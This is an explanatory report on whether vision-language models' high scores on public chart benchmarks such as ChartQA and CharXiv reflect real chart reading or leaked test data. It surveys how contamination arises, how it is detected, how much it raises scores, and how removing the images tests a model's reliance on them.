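# Do high scores on public chart benchmarks show visual reasoning or leaked test data?

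## What do chart benchmarks test, and what could a high score mean?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The large commercial chatbots run on VLMs, so a user can upload a photograph, scanned form or graph and ask about it. Chart question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image of a chart, such as a bar chart, line graph or scatter plot. Researchers have built tests for it since the late 2010s, partly because charts are common in business and science. Charts are also convenient for testing because each one combines numbers, labels and shapes in a single image, and a question about it usually has one short answer that anyone can check.

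A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that people use to compare models. Each item in a chart benchmark has a chart image, a question about the chart and a reference answer. The model receives the image and the question, and its score is the share of items on which its answer matches the reference. On the best-known chart benchmarks, the leading models' scores have risen from about 50% to more than 90% within a few years. But most of the charts, questions and answers are on the public internet, and developers train VLMs on text and images from there. A high score could mean that a model reads charts well, but it could also mean that the model's training data included the test and its answers.

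Benchmark authors guard against this by dividing their items into splits. Developers may train on the training split and check progress on the validation split, but they keep the test split out of training so that it measures performance on unseen questions. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) assigns 28,299 questions to training, 1,920 to validation and 2,500 to the test. Training on the training split is legitimate and can raise a score substantially. VisionTaPas, one of the paper's own models, answered 45.52% of the test questions correctly after training on ChartQA's training questions, but only 31.96% after training on an older benchmark instead. Some of this kind of gain comes from learning one benchmark's chart styles and common question types. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) suspected this of the open models of their day, whose training and evaluation charts looked very similar.

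Contamination is a different problem. It is the presence of benchmark test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data.

### The main benchmarks

The early chart benchmarks were enormous because software made them. For FigureQA and DVQA, programs drew charts from invented numbers and filled in question templates. Every answer in FigureQA is yes or no. PlotQA's charts show real data, but software drew them too, and its questions also come from templates.

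| Benchmark | Year | Source of the charts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigureQA | 2017 | Software, invented data | 180,000 charts, 2.3 million questions |
| DVQA | 2018 | Software, invented data | 300,000 charts, 3.4 million questions |
| PlotQA | 2020 | Software, real data | 224,000 charts, 28 million questions |
| ChartQA | 2022 | Four websites | About 21,000 charts, 32,719 questions |
| CharXiv | 2024 | Scientific preprints | 2,323 charts, 11,615 questions |
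| ChartQAPro | 2025 | 99 online sources | 1,341 charts, 1,948 questions |
| ChartMuseum | 2025 | 184 websites | 928 images, 1,162 questions |

ChartQA switched to published charts, collected from the statistics portal Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowd workers wrote 9,608 of the questions, and a language model generated the rest from written summaries of the charts. The paper reports that about three quarters of a sample of 300 human-written questions needed at least two operations, such as calculating differences and then finding the largest.

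For CharXiv, Wang and colleagues took figures from papers posted between 2020 and 2023 on arXiv, a server for scientific preprints, and had graduate students select varied charts by hand. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions, on things like titles and axis labels, and one reasoning question that requires comparing or estimating values. The team wrote the reasoning questions to be answerable from the chart alone, without a caption or specialist knowledge. Developers now quote the score on these questions alone as "CharXiv Reasoning". CharXiv has no training split. The team published the answers for 1,000 validation charts and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private to prevent leakage.

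The two benchmarks from 2025 were reactions to the narrowness of the older ones. Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) objected that ChartQA drew on few sources and often had the values printed on the bars. Their benchmark, *ChartQAPro*, includes dashboards and infographics as well as ordinary charts, and some questions that the chart cannot answer, which a model should recognise as unanswerable. For *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had thirteen computer scientists write every question without help from a language model, and aimed for questions that are hard to answer by reading the text in the image.

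### Scoring

Deciding whether an answer matches the reference can be difficult, because a model may write "3 dollars" where the reference has "$3", or read 41 off an unlabelled bar whose true value is 40. ChartQA accepts a number within 5% of the reference and requires an exact match for everything else. If the reference is 40, any answer from 38 to 42 counts. ChartQA adopted the rule from PlotQA to allow for small errors by the software used at the time to extract data from chart images. Applied literally to a question whose answer is the year 2015, the rule would accept any year from 1915 to 2115.

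CharXiv's answers include Greek letters and mathematical notation, which people can type in several correct ways, so Wang and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade responses. GPT-4o extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the reference and gives one point or none. ChartMuseum also uses a model for grading. Tang and colleagues included only questions with a single definite answer, so the grading needs no numerical tolerance.

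Using a model as the judge can also introduce scoring errors. While preparing the system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic found that its usual judge sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts, which lowered CharXiv scores. The company switched to a newer judge. It also began leaving the tested model's reasoning in the transcript the judge reads, which made almost no difference for most models but noticeably lowered Claude Opus 4.6's CharXiv score.

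### How fast scores rose

The best image-only system in the original ChartQA paper answered 51.84% of the test questions correctly. Three years later, Masry, Islam and colleagues cited a score of 90.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close together near the top to distinguish the models.

Scores on CharXiv Reasoning followed the same pattern in less time. In June 2024, Wang and colleagues reported 47.1% for GPT-4o, the best model they tested, and 80.5% for human participants. By November 2025, a model had passed the human score. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, transcribed a Google model card that listed Gemini 3 Pro at 81.4%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, both without tools. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported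 88.9% for that model. The highest scores come from a leaderboard run by Mercor, a data vendor, which lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.1%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max at 94.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 94.6% on the original benchmark.

These numbers are less comparable than they look. The real difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is probably smaller than the reported gap of almost 25 points, because Opus 4.6 is the model that lost points when Anthropic changed what the judge reads. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model of the same generation, got 73.1% in the same evaluation.

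Scores also depend on whether the model can use tools. "Without tools" means the model answers from the image as given. With tools, it can crop and enlarge the image and run image-analysis code on it, and Mythos 5 then reaches 93.5%. Differences of a few points between two organisations' figures could easily come from settings like these. The human score of 80.5% isn't an upper limit, since Wang and colleagues thought that marking errors and participants' slips might explain much of the shortfall from 100%.

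Anthropic runs CharXiv on the 1,000 validation questions, the part of the benchmark whose answers are public, so leakage could affect its scores.

Scores on the 2025 benchmarks have risen too, though unevenly. On ChartMuseum, Tang and colleagues reported 63.0% for the best model and 93% for people; Mythos 5 scores 85.9% without tools. On ChartQAPro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 55.81% and Mythos 5 scores 71.6%. Anthropic marked ChartQAPro by fixed rules and ChartMuseum with a model judge, so differences in how strictly answers were marked may explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks.

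Developers have begun to move to other benchmarks. The multimodal section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, replaces CharXiv with a benchmark called Chartography. Its 100 tasks use specialised graphics such as survival curves, wind roses and Bode plots, and experts set the acceptable range of answers for each chart. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. Surge AI, which made the benchmark, reported a top score of 45% at launch. Its *Chartography* leaderboard has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71%.

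### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose a benchmark contains a bar chart of the 2010 populations of China, India, the United States and Indonesia. The question is "Which had more people, China or Indonesia?" and the reference answer is China. A model can arrive at that answer in at least four ways.

A model can answer a question about which of two bars is taller by reading the chart's marks. It finds the two names on the axis, follows each to its bar, compares the heights and gives the name under the taller bar. This is the method the question writer intended.

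A model can also answer correctly through memorisation, which means giving a test item's answer because it stored that item in training. If the chart, the question and the answer were all in the training data, the model may have stored the link between the question and the answer "China". A model that relies on this link would still answer "China" if someone erased the bars.

A model can also answer by factual recall, which means using knowledge of the facts behind a chart without having seen the benchmark item. For example, many documents unrelated to the benchmark mention that China has more people than Indonesia. ChartQA offers many opportunities for factual recall because its charts come from widely read publishers and cover subjects like politics, the economy and health. Its 5% tolerance also allows approximate answers. If asked for China's population in 2010, a model that recalls "about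 1.3 billion" is close enough to the true 1.34 billion to score the point without using the chart. CharXiv should be less exposed, since hardly anyone outside the original paper will have written about which of two curves in its third figure ends higher. However, the paper's own text may describe the figure, and that text is online.

Finally, the model can guess from the wording. The question names two countries, so a random guess has a 50% chance of being right, and always choosing the first name would also give the right answer here. Open-ended questions are harder to guess. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess the answers to CharXiv's reasoning questions without the charts, it got 10.8% right.

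A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips the chart reading the question was meant to test. Memorisation, factual recall and guessing are all shortcuts. A right answer earns the same point however the model reached it, so a score of 90% could come mostly from reading the charts or largely from shortcuts. A model can also combine the two in a single answer. For example, it might judge from the axis that a bar stands at around 1.3, then settle on 1.34 because it already has a rough idea of the figure.

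### Contamination and memorisation

Neither contamination nor memorisation can be inferred from evidence of the other. Contamination is in the corpus, where whoever holds it can find it by searching, while detecting memorisation takes experiments on the model.

Test items in a training corpus may not raise a model's score. A single copy of a question among trillions of words may leave the model with nothing it can use. The copy may also be incomplete. For example, a data file might hold CharXiv's questions and answers as text but none of the charts. A question like "Which line ends highest?" could apply to thousands of figures, so a model that has memorized the text would still have to work out which answer goes with the chart in front of it. Anthropic found most of CharXiv's question-answer pairs in its own training corpus and ran a separate experiment to estimate their effect on the score.

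The opposite inference, that a corpus contains the test because a model appears to have memorised it, needs more care. Memorising an item does require exposure to it in some form, but that may have been a paraphrase, translation or screenshot that a search for exact matches would miss, so the corpus would look clean. Perhaps more often, the model hasn't memorised the item and can answer the population question without the chart by using geographic facts learned in training.

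A model that has memorised an answer may still have the skill to work it out. Anthropic describes a case from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which Mythos Preview developed and tested its own solution, and at the end reproduced the exact helper functions of the reference solution. The model had apparently memorised the answer but could also solve the problem itself. The same may be true of charts. If a model has memorised an item, its correct answer to that item isn't evidence of skill, but the memorisation doesn't show whether it could answer a new one.

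### What counts as visual reasoning

Visual reasoning is deriving an answer from the marks in the image, so that the answer changes correctly when the marks change. On the original population chart, a model can correctly answer China by comparing the bars, but also by relying on the stored test item, general knowledge or the order of the names, and its answer doesn't show which it did. If we redraw the chart so that Indonesia's bar is taller than China's and keep the question word for word, the right answer according to the chart becomes Indonesia. A model that compares the bars will then answer Indonesia, while a model that relies on any of the other three will still answer China.

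The word "correctly" is needed because an answer can change without following the evidence. A model that switches from "China" to "India" on the redrawn chart has reacted to something in the picture, but it hasn't read the bars. A correct answer on one redrawn chart is also weak evidence when the question offers only two names, because the model could have guessed. The test gives stronger evidence when it uses many charts and questions with many possible answers.

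Tang and colleagues use "visual reasoning" more narrowly, to mean inferences that come more naturally from looking than from words, such as seeing that two variables in a scatter plot rise together. They count reading a printed label as textual reasoning. If someone redraws a bar chart with new values written on the bars, a model can pass the test of change by reading the digits, without comparing any heights. Reading the text could be enough for many ChartQA questions. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract only the written text from each chart, with some notes on colour, and then answer the questions from that text without the image. It scored 74.1%, against 87.4% with the image. On ChartMuseum, where they separated visual from textual questions, every model did much worse on the visual ones.

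## How does benchmark data get into training corpora, and how much does it raise scores?

Developers usually train a VLM in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data, largely text and images from web crawls. Instruction tuning comes later and uses a much smaller collection of questions with good answers. Benchmark items can enter the data at either stage, even if nobody adds them deliberately.

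### Routes into the training data

Many benchmark charts were online before the benchmark existed. A crawler that visits Statista or the Pew Research Center can pick up the same charts that ChartQA uses, and one that downloads arXiv papers will collect CharXiv's figures along with the text discussing them. Anthropic describes this material as so widespread in web-scale corpora that removing all of it is inherently difficult. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) calls this image-only leakage when the training data contains the test images but not their annotations. A model can't memorize the answer to a particular test question from image-only leakage, although the article around a chart often states its main numbers.

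Benchmark authors publish their question files so that others can run the test, and some of those people copy the questions and answers into new datasets, which can then end up in training corpora. For example, *OpenVisTool Bench*, a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists CharXiv questions in plain text with their answers and image file names. One row has a question about the approximate contour value in a subplot where "Mole percent W is 9 and Mole percent Zr is 4", with the answer 400. A developer who removed CharXiv's own files from a crawl could still have this copy. The question is also specific enough to identify its chart, so a model could learn the answer from the text alone.

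Some benchmark creators try to keep their questions out of training data with a canary string, a unique code that they put in their files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. This fails if someone reposts the questions without the code, or if developers don't filter for it. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Google uses other filtering methods instead, and both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce canary strings. But the strings also appear in blog posts about AI evaluation, so a model that can reproduce one hasn't necessarily trained on any test questions.

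Developers also add benchmark data on purpose, by putting training splits into their instruction data. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merges more than 200 public datasets into an open training collection with 24 million samples. The collection has 28,287 question-and-answer turns from ChartQA, almost exactly the size of ChartQA's training split. It also has 1.3 million turns from FigureQA, 2.3 million from DVQA and 20.2 million from PlotQA, which alone supplies more than a fifth of all the turns in FineVision. The last three counts are well below the full sizes of those benchmarks, which suggests that the team used only their training splits too.

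Finally, a corpus can contain near-copies of test items that weren't taken directly from the benchmark. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate if it has the same meaning as a test item but different wording. The paper notes that developers now often generate training data by having models rephrase existing text, which produces semantic duplicates in bulk. Two people can also write equivalent questions independently. That seems quite likely for charts of well-known statistics, since a chart of four countries' populations, for example, supports only a few distinct questions.

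### Searching the text

Outside researchers can search only the few corpora that developers have published. The simplest search looks for documents that contain an exact string from a test item. The string has to be distinctive, because a search for "China" would return millions of unrelated documents. Exact search misses copies that differ by even one character, though removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation first catches some of these. It also misses paraphrases, translations and screenshots.

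Searching for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, allows for some differences in wording. The program splits both the test item and the document into overlapping runs and counts how many they share. "Which had more people, China or Indonesia?" and its paraphrase "Did China or Indonesia have more people?" each contain five three-word runs, but they share only "China or Indonesia". They share no five-word runs. Short runs produce many accidental matches, so filters tend to use longer ones. But many chart questions are short, and a filter that looks for thirteen-word runs can't test a seven-word question.

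Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose full training data is public. They compared meanings instead of words, using a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then had a language model judge whether the training texts with the closest embeddings were equivalent to the test items.

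A search of Olmo 3's training data found far more overlap with benchmarks than the developers' own filtering would suggest. At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, had exact duplicates in the data for one of the later training stages. For CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, 77.5% had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. Checking only the single closest match for each problem lowered the figure to 28.4%, so a low rate can mean that a search checked too few matches. Embedding all the data also takes a lot of compute, and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, though it covered all of the data from later stages.

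### Searching the images

An ordinary file comparison misses a copy of an image saved in a different format, so developers often use a perceptual hash. This is a short code that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly. In the simplest version, a program shrinks the image to a small grid of grey cells, calculates their average darkness, and writes 1 for each cell darker than average and 0 for the rest. To compare two images, it counts the positions where their codes differ.

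Suppose a publisher's image has the four-country population chart in its left half and explanatory text in its right half. On a four-by-four grid, the bars for China and India share the first column, and the much shorter bars for the United States and Indonesia share the second. The first column is dark from top to bottom, the second is dark only in its bottom cell, and the two text columns are light. The code, row by row, is 1000 1000 1000 1100. Halving the image's width and height doesn't change the code, because each cell still covers the same part of the picture.

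Now suppose someone crops away the text panel. The chart fills the whole image, and each bar has a column to itself.

| Row of cells | Original or resized image | Cropped image | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| Second | 1000 | 1100 | 1 |
| Third | 1000 | 1100 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1100 | 1111 | 2 |

Four of the 16 bits differ. A filter that tolerates one differing bit would catch the resized copy but miss the cropped one, even though the cropped copy still shows everything needed to answer the question.

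Two charts with different answers can also have the same hash. If we swap the heights of the American and Indonesian bars in the original image, the cell they share stays equally dark, so the code is identical. But the answer to "Which had more people, the United States or Indonesia?" changes to Indonesia. Hashes in real use are longer, often 64 bits, and compare patterns of light and dark in more sophisticated ways, but they still discard fine detail, which the answer to a chart question often depends on.

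Image embeddings are more flexible. A neural network converts each image into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how alike the images are. For embeddings *q* and *c* this is *q · c* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Ramos and colleagues used embeddings to find the training images nearest to each test image, and counted a pair as identical if the similarity was at least 0.98 and nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

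To check these thresholds, they took 5,000 photographs from a collection of about 31,800 and tried to match altered versions to the originals. Both thresholds caught every unaltered copy. When the team cropped, rotated, recoloured, blurred or shrank the photographs, the 0.98 threshold caught 8% of the copies and the 0.95 threshold caught 16%. Some of the alterations were harsh, such as inverted colours and 45-degree rotations, so the method probably misses fewer of the copies that circulate on the web. The team describe their leakage rates as conservative because they chose strict thresholds to keep false alarms close to zero.

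False matches are a serious problem with charts, even at a strict similarity threshold. Wiedmann and colleagues used embeddings from a network trained to detect copied images, with a threshold of 0.95. Their examples of false matches include charts that share a template but have different numbers. Like the swapped bars, these are different test items with different answers. The search also missed some matching hand drawings that scored just below the threshold.

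*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared images from SLAKE, a medical benchmark, with figures from published papers. One embedding network flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images as having a very close match, while another flagged 4.2%. Neither percentage is a leakage rate, because the researchers inspected every flagged image by hand and found that the matches were the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. A flagged chart needs the same manual check before anyone counts it as leaked.

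### CharXiv in Anthropic's corpus

The most direct evidence of a chart benchmark getting into training data comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic dropped every training sample with an image whose perceptual hash matched that of an image in one of its multimodal evaluations. It then searched for CharXiv's evaluation images, and searched the full pretraining data for exact matches to the text of selected CharXiv items. Despite the image filter, most of the question-answer pairs it checked were in the corpus.

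Anthropic chose items with distinctive answer text, which makes sense for an exact search because "Transit + RV" is much easier to trace than "3" or "blue". But the items weren't a random sample, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it checked or the exact share it found, so the result doesn't establish that more than half of all CharXiv questions were in the corpus. That is still likely, because people usually repost a benchmark's questions as a file or table, and a file that contains the items with distinctive answers will normally contain many of the others.

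The finding also exposes a gap in the filter, because an image hash can remove a training sample that includes the chart but not a web page that has only the questions and answers. To catch those pages, a developer also has to filter text, and a text filter tuned to long passages can easily miss a short question with a one-word answer. Anthropic separately estimated the effect on CharXiv scores by rewriting a sample of the items.

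MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of questions with images from sources such as university exams and textbooks. Anthropic found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mostly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls that had repackaged the original material. Anthropic doesn't explain how the images got past its filter. The repackaged versions may have been cropped or combined with other material, which can change an image's hash enough to prevent a match.

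Anthropic decided not to report a score for MMMU-Pro. For CharXiv, it could write new questions of roughly equal difficulty and compare the results, but it could do this for only a few MMMU-Pro questions, mainly those about charts and figures. It thought that testing only those would give a biased picture of the whole benchmark. CharXiv stayed in the system card because Anthropic could estimate the effect of the leak, not because the benchmark's data was cleaner.

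### Leakage rates in open training data

Wiedmann and colleagues provide the best numbers on benchmark leakage in open VLM training data. They compared the images in FineVision and three older collections with the test images of 66 public benchmarks, and flagged every training image that was too similar to one of them. They then trained a small VLM (460 million parameters) on each collection, with and without the flagged images, and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks, including ChartQA.

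| Training collection | Images | Share flagged | Fall in average score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 1.6 points |

These percentages are shares of the training data, so we can't tell from them what fraction of any benchmark leaked. FineVision has the lowest rate, but 1% of its 17.3 million images is more than 170,000, which is more than were flagged in any of the other three datasets. Wiedmann and colleagues show the overlap for individual benchmarks only as colours in a chart and give no figure for ChartQA. They released FineVision with the flagged images still in it because they didn't consider a high similarity score proof of contamination.

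The drops in score are consistent with leakage having helped, but the loss of useful training data could also explain them. The flagged images include false matches, such as charts that use the same template as a test chart but show different numbers. Removing these takes away legitimate practice on the kind of image the benchmarks use. A comparison run that removed an equal number of similar but unleaked images would help separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the drop of 1.6 to 3.7 points is better read as the combined effect of losing leaked test images and useful training data.

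Earlier estimates of leakage in image data vary widely. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three general VLM benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three image collections often used for pretraining. In the pairing with the most overlap, 84.46% of the benchmark's images had a close match in the training data. The study also used GPT-4 to judge whether the caption of the matching training image was enough to answer the test question, and the highest rate was 33.13%.

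Ramos and colleagues found at most about 10% leakage in photographs from seven popular datasets. They also report that the developers of two earlier image models estimated the overlap between their own training and test images, one at up to 21.5% and the other at between 1% and 5%. Some of the variation must be real, because the studies used different benchmarks and training data. But Yang and colleagues counted any pair with a similarity above 0.9 as a match, a much looser threshold than the 0.95 used by Ramos and colleagues. The 84% figure is best treated as the share of images with a very similar counterpart, and some of those counterparts will be different pictures of similar things.

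The caption test is still relevant to charts. An article published alongside a Pew chart may state that 62% of adults hold some opinion, and that sentence can answer a ChartQA question written later. Searching the training data for the question's text would not find that sentence.

### How much exposure raises a score

The most careful experiments on how much this raises scores used text and code, not images. Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR (reasoning about murder mysteries), ZebraLogic and MBPP (short Python exercises), and split each benchmark in half. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of the items in one half, then tested it on both. Some copies were exact and others were semantic duplicates, such as a murder mystery rewritten from the same clues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a range where the team tried several kinds of rewriting.

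| Training | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, held-out half | ZebraLogic, trained half | ZebraLogic, held-out half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole benchmark) | 66.0 | 66.0 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, scores rose by about 22 points on both the mysteries the model had trained on and the held-out ones. The model can't have memorised the held-out answers, so it must have learned something about how MuSR mysteries work. That knowledge didn't help with TrueDetective, a different benchmark of detective puzzles, where the score stayed between 27% and 30%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves at the benchmark but not at the broader skill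 the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The other two benchmarks don't show the same pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score by more than 8 points. Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises raised the score by almost 17 points on the trained half and only about 2 on the held-out half, as we would expect from memorisation. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised the model's score on a separate coding benchmark by nearly 12 points, so it seems to have taught the model something more general.

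Olmo 3 trained on the questions, the final answers, and reasoning that a stronger model wrote out for each item. The gain on MuSR was larger when a better model wrote the reasoning. A web page listing CharXiv questions with one-word answers contains no such reasoning, so it would probably raise scores by far less than 22 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller, more realistic amount of contamination. They replaced 5% of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of one half of MuSR. The model trained on the clean set scored 50.0% on the benchmark. The model trained on the contaminated set scored 66.4% on the half it had trained on in rewritten form and 54.4% on the other half. The gain on the rewritten half is substantial, but the gain on the other half is only about five or six questions out of 125. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3, the contaminated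 model scored slightly lower on the held-out half than the clean one.

The dose is probably not realistic for charts. The team based it on how often semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises appear in Olmo 3's training data, and simple Python exercises are very common on the web. The same search found no duplicates of MuSR. CharXiv's questions are about individual scientific figures, so they presumably have few duplicates too, except where someone has reposted them.

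*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), another experiment without images, used tasks where skill doesn't help. Each task asks for a database query or a Python function with one value missing, and offers four candidates for that value. For example, the task might be to keep all records above a threshold, where the threshold could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The correct value depends on an arbitrary code attached to the task, and nothing in the task reveals the link, so a model that hasn't seen the link in training can only guess.

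Singh divided the tasks into two halves and trained two versions of each model, one on the links for the first half and the other on the links for the second. The effect of exposure is the accuracy of the version that had seen a task's link minus the accuracy of the version that hadn't, averaged over all the tasks. Because each task serves as its own control, the effect can't be due to the leaked items being easier, which is a problem for most comparisons of leaked and clean items in real benchmarks.

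Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%. The gains were almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points). Renaming the data fields made the gains much smaller in two of the four model-language combinations and left them about the same in the other two, but they were still clear in all four (2.80 to 5.60 points). So rewording a leaked question doesn't remove the benefit of having seen it if the answer stays the same.

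These gains came from concentrated training that repeated each record 32 times, and Singh warns that they aren't an estimate of the average effect of contamination from the web. They also come from tasks where a model without the leaked information has to guess. On a real chart benchmark, a strong model can read many of the answers from the charts, and a memorised answer raises its score only where it would otherwise have been wrong. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions by reading the chart and has memorised the answers to a random 10%. Memorisation then helps with only a fifth of that 10%, and the score rises from 80% to 82%. If the model could answer only 50% by reading, the same memorised answers would raise its score to 55%.

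Which answers a model has memorised may depend on how difficult the questions are. If developers or testers discuss the hardest items most often online, memorisation could help on the questions where models fail to read the chart. Ramos and colleagues also found that leaked images sometimes lowered a model's score, because their labels in the training data differed from those in the test.

Experiments on VLMs are scarcer. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately contaminated open VLMs, but mainly to test a detection method. The FineVision comparison is still the closest to an estimate for ordinary training data that includes charts, and it gives an average over 11 benchmarks for a very small model. A figure of 2 or 3 points for ChartQA or CharXiv would be a guess, particularly for a model hundreds of times larger, since larger models tend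 to memorise more but can also answer more questions without memorising.

### Does training on the training split count?

Training on a benchmark's training split doesn't count as leakage by the definition used here, because the items in that split are different from those in the test. There is also a reasonable argument that developers should train on as many common tasks as possible. Training on thousands of bar charts, for example, is a sensible way to build a model that answers questions about them. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this argument but doubt that covering many familiar tasks is equivalent to being able to handle new ones.

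Training on a benchmark's training split changes what the score means. The held-out gains on MuSR show how much a model can learn from other items in the same benchmark, and VisionTaPas's gain from ChartQA's training questions may partly have the same cause. Two models that both score 85% on ChartQA aren't equally good at reading unfamiliar charts if only one has trained on 28,000 ChartQA questions. Because instruction data like FineVision circulates widely, most leaderboard readers can't tell which models have trained on these questions.

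Test data can also leak into a benchmark's own training split. Ramos and colleagues found images shared between the training and test splits of every dataset they analysed. Those were photographs, but a chart benchmark could have the same problem if its creators divided the questions without checking whether the same chart, or a nearly identical one from the following year, appeared in both splits. A developer who trained only on the official training split would then have contaminated data without having done anything wrong.

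The name of a split isn't a reliable guide to what a model was trained on either. Anthropic originally stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In November 2025, it corrected the card to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The card had also included scores on the public test set, which would not have measured performance on unseen puzzles. Anthropic replaced them with scores on a semi-private set that it hadn't trained on.

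CharXiv has no training split, so the risk comes from its validation questions. Their answers are public, and a developer looking for practice material might easily consider them acceptable to train on. A model trained on them would have already seen the questions used for Anthropic's reported scores.

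## Can models answer chart questions without seeing the chart?

Searching training data shows what a model could have memorised, but few people outside the developer can do it. Anyone who can query a model can instead use image ablation, which means asking the benchmark's questions with the charts removed or replaced to see how much accuracy depends on them. If a model scored 85% with the charts and 80% without them, its score would be poor evidence that it can read a chart.

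### The four conditions

Take the chart of four countries' populations in 2010 again, with two questions, one that names its subject and one that doesn't. Suppose a model knows the population figures but has never seen the benchmark.

| Condition | What the model receives | "Which had more people, China or Indonesia?" | "What is the value of the tallest bar?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image | The population chart | China | 1.34 billion |
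| No image | The question alone | China | Nothing to base an answer on |
| Unrelated chart | A chart of coffee exports | China | The value of the tallest coffee bar |
| Caption only | A sentence saying that the chart shows the 2010 populations of the four countries | China | 1.34 billion, from general knowledge |

To test models without the chart, some researchers leave the image out, or substitute a plain grey or white picture if a model won't run without one. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, argue against blank images because they rarely appear in training data and models may respond to them unpredictably. They replace the image with one from another test item. That keeps the input normal, but a model may then read an answer off the wrong chart when it would otherwise have used its general knowledge.

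The caption condition tests whether a written description can replace the chart. The result depends on the captioner, because a bad caption can lower the score. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, give an example from a benchmark of simple 3D shapes, in which a small yellow cube is partly hidden behind another object. The captioning model described the cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded". A VLM answered "cube" when given the picture and "cylinder" when given only the caption.

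### Multi-modal gain and leakage

Developers usually build a VLM by adding an image-processing component to a text-only language model and training the combination on images and text together. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, defines two measures from three scores: the VLM's score with images (*S*ᵥ), its score without them (*S*₀), and the score of the original language model, which also gets only the text (*S*ₜ).

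Multi-modal gain = *S*ᵥ − *S*₀

Multi-modal leakage = max(0, *S*₀ − *S*ₜ)

The gain is how much the model's score improves when it is given the images. The leakage is how much its text-only score improved after multimodal training. It is called leakage because if a VLM can answer questions without their images, and the language model inside it can't, the multimodal training data may have contained those questions.

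The paper's most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, an open VLM, on MMMU, a multiple-choice benchmark of college-level questions with images. The VLM scored 44.8% with the images and 43.6% without them, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. The gain is therefore 1.2 points (44.8 − 43.6), and the leakage is 17.9 points (43.6 − 25.7). At face value, the images barely helped the model, and most of its score did not depend on seeing them.

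But the language model's 25.7% is barely above the 22.1% expected from random choice, partly because language models often refuse to answer questions about an image they can't see. Two worked examples in the prompt reduce these refusals. With them, the same language model scored 35.1%, which lowers the leakage to 8.5 points. The effect is even larger for OpenAI's GPT-4V on the general benchmark SEED-Bench. Its language model scored 10.1% without examples, far below chance, and 26.8% with two, so the leakage falls from 18.3 points to 1.6.

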